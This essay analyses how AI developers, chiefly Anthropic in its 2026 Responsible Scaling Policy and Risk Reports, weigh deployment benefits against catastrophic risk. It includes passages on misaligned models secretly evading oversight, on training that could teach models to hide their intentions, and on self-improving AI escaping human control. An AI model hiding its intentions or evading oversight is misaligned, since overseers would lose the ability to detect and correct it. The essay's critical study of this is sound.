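A rough calculation shows how much the case for delaying a launch depends on whether future people count. About 62 million people die each year, and if a launch could have saved all of them, a year's delay would mean losing that many lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. If 800 billion future people count equally, a cut of less than 0.01 points is enough. Some philosophers deny that failing to create a happy person is a loss like a death, and would stay closer to the higher figure. But even people who reject equal weight for future generations usually want humanity to survive, and Bostrom's models don't include that preference.

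Someone can give weight to future people and still accept some extinction risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors should be willing to take larger risks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess, and old or seriously ill people might answer differently. But the comparison with surgery is weak on consent, because patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation, while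 even a majority vote would expose the minority to a risk they had refused. Bostrom answers that one can study the trade-offs without settling who should decide. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but a developer can't treat the calculation as permission.

The 29% cutoff applies only when the alternative is never to have the technology, but the benefits might also arrive later. Suppose ten more years of work would produce the same AI with no risk of extinction. On Jones's assumptions, with γ at 2 and both benefits included, waiting is better if the risk of launching now is above 5.8%. If the delay only halved the risk, the cutoff would be about 10%.

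Less dangerous AI might also provide the main benefit. If specialised medical systems would double life expectancy anyway, that gain belongs in the baseline. A riskier general system would then add only faster growth, and the acceptable risk would fall from 29% to 4.3%. Bostrom agrees that such a medical breakthrough would justify longer delays, even if it were only expected. But he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most patients.

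## How AI developers justify going ahead in their own reports

Jones and Bostrom ask whether humanity should accept the risks of advanced AI, but a developer has to decide what to do with its own models. Anthropic has promised to publish its reasoning every three to six months. Its reports cover risks in detail but benefits only briefly. Most of the benefits listed come from Anthropic's position as a leading AI company, so they do little to justify releasing any particular model.

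### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version in early December. It covers only catastrophic risks. These come from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of such weapons, AI systems that sabotage the organisations using them, and AI that automates research. Each Risk Report has to work through three judgements in order:

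1. For each threat, how much risk remains once safeguards are in place?
2. How high is the risk overall?
3. Do the benefits justify the risks, and if so, why?

Anthropic calls the third judgement the risk-benefit determination, and its policy describes it in one sentence. That sentence doesn't specify which benefits count, how to measure them, or by how much they must exceed the risks. The rules on risk are far more detailed. For example, one of the two tests for automated research is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, and the policy includes a long definition of how to determine this.

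A Risk Report also covers all of Anthropic's public models together, and Anthropic does not publish a new report with each model. If the company releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require a new risk-benefit determination. Anthropic can therefore release a model without ever publishing a comparison of that model's own benefits and harms.

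The policy adds requirements when Anthropic relies on marginal risk, that is, when it judges the absolute risk across the industry to be high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

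Normally Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. This is a sensible precaution, since every developer can use the marginal-risk argument at once. But Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the argument played a major part. It rated the risks low in both of its 2026 reports, so it should not yet have needed the extra approvals.

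Some promises depend on what rivals do, under the terms of an appendix. A "highly capable" model here is one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model like its own | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that every rival at this level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
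| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a careless rival close behind, the situation Anthropic worries about most. It also includes no commitment for cases where Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. The company is therefore free to proceed when it is uncertain about them, whereas in a safety case uncertainty counts against the developer. However, Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

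### Why Anthropic gave up its fixed limit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy a model unless safeguards kept catastrophic risks "below acceptable levels", which amounted to a veto. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026, mainly because of the argument against one developer pausing while others continue.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had found its limits hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic added that one company might be unable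 to reach the highest safety levels, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker argument for the change than it seems, because if Anthropic can't tell whether a model has crossed a limit, it also can't tell how much risk to weigh against the benefits. Unreliable tests are a reason for a wider safety margin under either system. The argument that some limits may be impossible to meet is better, since a company that can't meet a limit will be tempted to redefine it. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have made its higher safety levels easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat their purpose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly lists perverse incentives under the old policy among the company's justifications.

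The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected to face that situation. It said the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anyone who joined or supported the company because of the promise has a fair complaint, even if the new policy is more realistic.

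### The February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under the new policy. Anthropic rated the risk from three of its four threats as "very low", in two cases adding "but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It then described three kinds of benefit:

| Benefit | Some of Anthropic's examples | What the benefit depends on |
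|---|---|---|
| Especially beneficial uses of AI | Discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits; tools that more than 10,000 scientists used in 28 days | Other companies would not have provided as much |
| Making safety practices practical | Published methods for training models and preventing jailbreaks | Other developers copy the practices, or lawmakers require them |
| Informing the world about AI | Research on dangerous behaviour; advice to lawmakers | People learn something they would not have learned otherwise |

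Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do "potentially beneficial" things. PRAISE would also require evidence of how likely each benefit is and how much it matters to the people who receive it.

The few figures measure Anthropic's efforts. A discount shows what the company gave up, and a count of users shows that scientists tried the tools, but neither shows how much research they completed sooner as a result. Anthropic doesn't put a number on the overall risk either, although it said on its web page about the policy that Risk Reports would "quantify risk". Because the risk is described in words and the benefits are given as a list, nobody can subtract one from the other. The determination is a judgement, but it doesn't come with the table of evidence and reasons that FDA reviewers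 fill in.

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the three benefits it needs to justify going ahead, so a reader who doubts that rivals copy its safety practices can't tell whether the conclusion holds without that benefit. Anthropic does point out that informing the world would still help if no rival copied those practices. But all three benefits depend on the company being at the frontier, and all would shrink if a university or a government institute could do the same work with access to other companies' models.

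The report uses a better baseline than most. Anthropic counts only the benefits it adds beyond those of the AI industry as a whole, so it doesn't take credit for everything people do with AI. It also describes both the risk its own systems add and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

#### Acceleration and other harms outside the total

The risk ratings leave out fraud, job losses and other harms that fall short of catastrophe, which Anthropic considers important but deals with elsewhere. Leaving them out is reasonable for a report on catastrophic risk, but a "societal" test should include them because society bears them too.

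A more serious gap concerns *acceleration*, the possibility that Anthropic's work helps other companies build dangerous AI sooner. Rivals can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which breaks its terms of service. They can also learn from leaked research or from seeing what is possible. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry.

Anthropic isn't sure whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the overall risk. It leaves less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and it gives governments less time to prepare. But it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and very advanced AI may arrive while computer hardware is still fairly scarce, which could prevent an even faster jump later.

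Anthropic calls acceleration a meaningful caveat but doesn't include it in the comparison. If B is the benefit of staying at the frontier, D the direct harm and A the harm from acceleration, then the company passes the test only if:

B > D + A

Suppose B is 10 units and D is 2. The company passes if A is below 8. If acceleration is helpful, A is negative and the company passes easily. Anthropic's risk ratings support the claim that D is small, but they don't measure A. A company that can't tell whether A is positive or negative can't be confident that B is greater than D and A combined.

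Anthropic could reply that, with risks this low, it doesn't need much benefit to justify a release, so a rough account of the benefits is enough. It expected its benefits section to become "more load-bearing" if risks rose. This would be a good reply if the only harms were direct ones.

### A benefit of the company or of the release?

Two of the three benefits, the safety practices and the public information, come mainly from having a frontier model to study. Releasing that model to more people doesn't necessarily increase either benefit. Even the first benefit is partly discounts and support for selected users, which a restricted release could also provide.

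Suppose that the developer in the invented example brings the public 40 units of benefit by staying at the frontier, and can stay there whichever option it chooses:

| Option | Benefit minus harm of the release | With the frontier benefit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full release | 45 | 85 |
| Vetted users only | 50 | 90 |
| Mixed release (only cyber vetted) | 77 | 117 |
| No release | 0 | 40 |

The 40 units raise every total by the same amount, so they don't affect the differences. They are a reason for the company to exist, but they can't justify opening the cyber ability to everyone. A developer that used them that way would be offering a package deal, like the one in the asthma trial.

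The benefit of staying at the frontier affects the choice only if some options would make the company lose its place there. Suppose that releasing the model only to vetted users would earn too little to pay for the next one. That option would then be worth 50 units, less than the 85 for full release. The mixed release would still be better than both if it earned enough. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore show how much money it needs and why a safer release couldn't raise it, but Anthropic's February report does neither.

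### What changed in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Recent cybersecurity incidents were part of the reason, according to Axios. Anthropic also saw signs that AI was speeding up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, although Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

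The misalignment section resembles a safety case. It has eight main claims, several with subclaims, and lists ways the argument could be wrong, so readers can see where it is weakest and challenge it there. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, identifies the first claim, that models are unlikely to be able to evade Anthropic's oversight secretly, as the most important. Much of the rest depends on it, because if models could hide bad behaviour, Anthropic's failure to find any would be poor evidence that there was none.

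The benefits section is longer than in February but reads more like a list of achievements. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says it includes Project Glasswing, limits on the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, support for state safety laws, safeguards, and work on model character and welfare. The conclusion is still that continued development passes a cost-benefit test. A higher risk doesn't have to reverse that conclusion, but Anthropic should be able to say how much more risk the benefits could outweigh.

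Anthropic lists some benefits without the corresponding harms. It counts Glasswing as a benefit, but the report doesn't include cyberattacks among its main threats, which Mowshowitz finds odd. Anthropic also counts its research on job losses as a benefit but leaves job losses caused by AI out of the risks. In the invented example, counting the cyber benefit of full release but not its cyber harm would give 115 − 20 = 95 units instead of 45. Anthropic does examine cyber risk in its system cards, but leaves it out when weighing benefits against harms.

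A proper comparison would depend heavily on the size of the risk, as some figures for biological weapons show. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic put the chance that a given group with enough resources would try to make a weapon much worse than Covid at 1–10%, and the chance that the attempt would succeed at 1–10%. It put the chance that someone would then use the weapon, or release it by accident, at 5–20% a decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates that Anthropic cites run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 a decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

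The highest of those estimates is 400 times the lowest. If AI increased the risk by a tenth, the added chance of such a catastrophe each decade would be one in 200,000 at the lowest estimate and one in 500 at the highest. Discounts and safety research might easily outweigh the smaller increase, but it is much less clear that they would outweigh the larger one, so calling the risk "low" isn't enough to show that the benefits outweigh it. Mowshowitz thinks even the top of Anthropic's range is too low.

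#### Failures that count both ways

Anthropic also disclosed several mistakes. It had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its biological weapons filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic introduced those filters in May 2025, so they must have been off for these exchanges when its February report listed them among its main protections. It had also let its models' written reasoning influence their training scores, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. This happened in about 5% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview.

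These failures weaken the claim that Anthropic is developing safety practices worth copying, but disclosing them supports the claim that it informs the world, because it could probably have kept most of them secret. The disclosure somewhat improved Mowshowitz's opinion of the company. But he thinks Anthropic several times concedes an objection without changing its conclusion.

He is also unconvinced by the cost-benefit test. He thinks the benefits are real but well short of what people had hoped for from Anthropic, and that the company "cannot be objective" about whether they justify pushing AI forward. He also thinks Anthropic's success has made OpenAI in particular push harder to catch up. An outsider could investigate this claim, for example by comparing rivals' spending and release dates before and after Anthropic's main launches.

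### Who checked the benefits?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed parts of both reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion in February that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, did so well on most of the tests that they could no longer measure its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey does not adequately support such a confident rating, even if the rating was right, because 16 people who work for the developer may share blind spots.

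For the August report, METR had extensive access to private information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything from the review and whether the review's findings depended on the removed material.

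Neither review covers the benefits, and Anthropic's policy doesn't list them among the topics for reviewers. Those topics include whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how good its reasoning is, and how to reduce the risks further. A reviewer could criticise the risk-benefit determination as part of the reasoning, but would not have to. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

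The August report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment section. This review may catch mistakes, but it does not replace a review by an independent reader.

A reviewer could check the benefits, at least in part. As evidence that others copy its safety practices, Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced them, but they might have adopted such frameworks anyway. The reviewer could ask the people who wrote those frameworks whether Anthropic's policy influenced them, and check whether rivals loosened their frameworks after Anthropic loosened its own. This work would suit historians or economists better than people who test models.

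### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI and Google give more weight to whether the remaining risk is acceptable than to benefits when they make their decisions. Meta's February 2025 framework described the benefits to society as the reason for developing advanced AI, but its rules depended on risk. Meta would not release a "high" risk model until it had reduced the risk, and it would stop developing a "critical" risk model.

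OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all made some allowance for what other companies do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that people could already create with other tools would not count.

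Anthropic is more open than the other developers about weighing benefits, which makes its reasoning easier to criticise. A company that only calls a risk acceptable may have considered the same benefits without writing them down. Risk-based rules have the advantage that developers can't openly use a large benefit to excuse a large risk. But OpenAI's exception weakens that protection, because several developers could each relax their safeguards in response to the others and each claim to add very little risk.

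### The November dispute

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and a group of prominent academics and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, which builds better versions of itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. The signatories reject what they call a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) focuses its complaint on the contrast between the company's safety branding and its conduct.

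*AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Their reasons for signing varied. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories included the engineer known as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement that wants faster AI development. Another was Nate Soares, whose institute has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The number of signatures shows wide distrust of Anthropic, but not agreement that racing is too dangerous.

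The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened" its safety pledges. Anthropic did weaken them, but it published the new policy with a long explanation and a list of changes.

Anthropic warns about AI while building it, and argues in its policy that a careful developer at the front may make the world safer. This position is not contradictory in itself, but whether the argument is right depends on how much safer the careful developer is and how much the race itself adds to the danger.

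Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 6% if a careful company builds self-improving AI first and 10% if a careless one does. By racing, the careful company raises its chance of being first from 20% to 50%:

- Without racing: 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 10% = 9.2%
- With racing: 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 10% = 8.0%

Racing lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points, provided it has no other effect. But if it also speeds up everyone else and leaves less time for safety research, the risk may rise whoever wins. An increase of more than 1.2 points would outweigh the gain. Anthropic admits in its report that it can't say whether acceleration raises or lowers the risk, and this is the main weakness in its defence. Its critics haven't measured the effect either, so they have shown that the argument is incomplete but not that it is wrong.

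The share sale made Anthropic's motives harder to judge. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that it raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A company would want such a sale whether it needed the money to stay at the frontier or simply wanted the money. Investors now have a financial interest in the conclusion that staying at the frontier is good for the world.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. No promise in the table of promises about rivals clearly required this, so it is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back voluntarily. It also suggests that the company doesn't think it has to release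 every model widely to stay at the frontier, which makes staying there a weaker reason for any one release. But the signatories object to building self-improving AI, which a company can still do while general release is paused.
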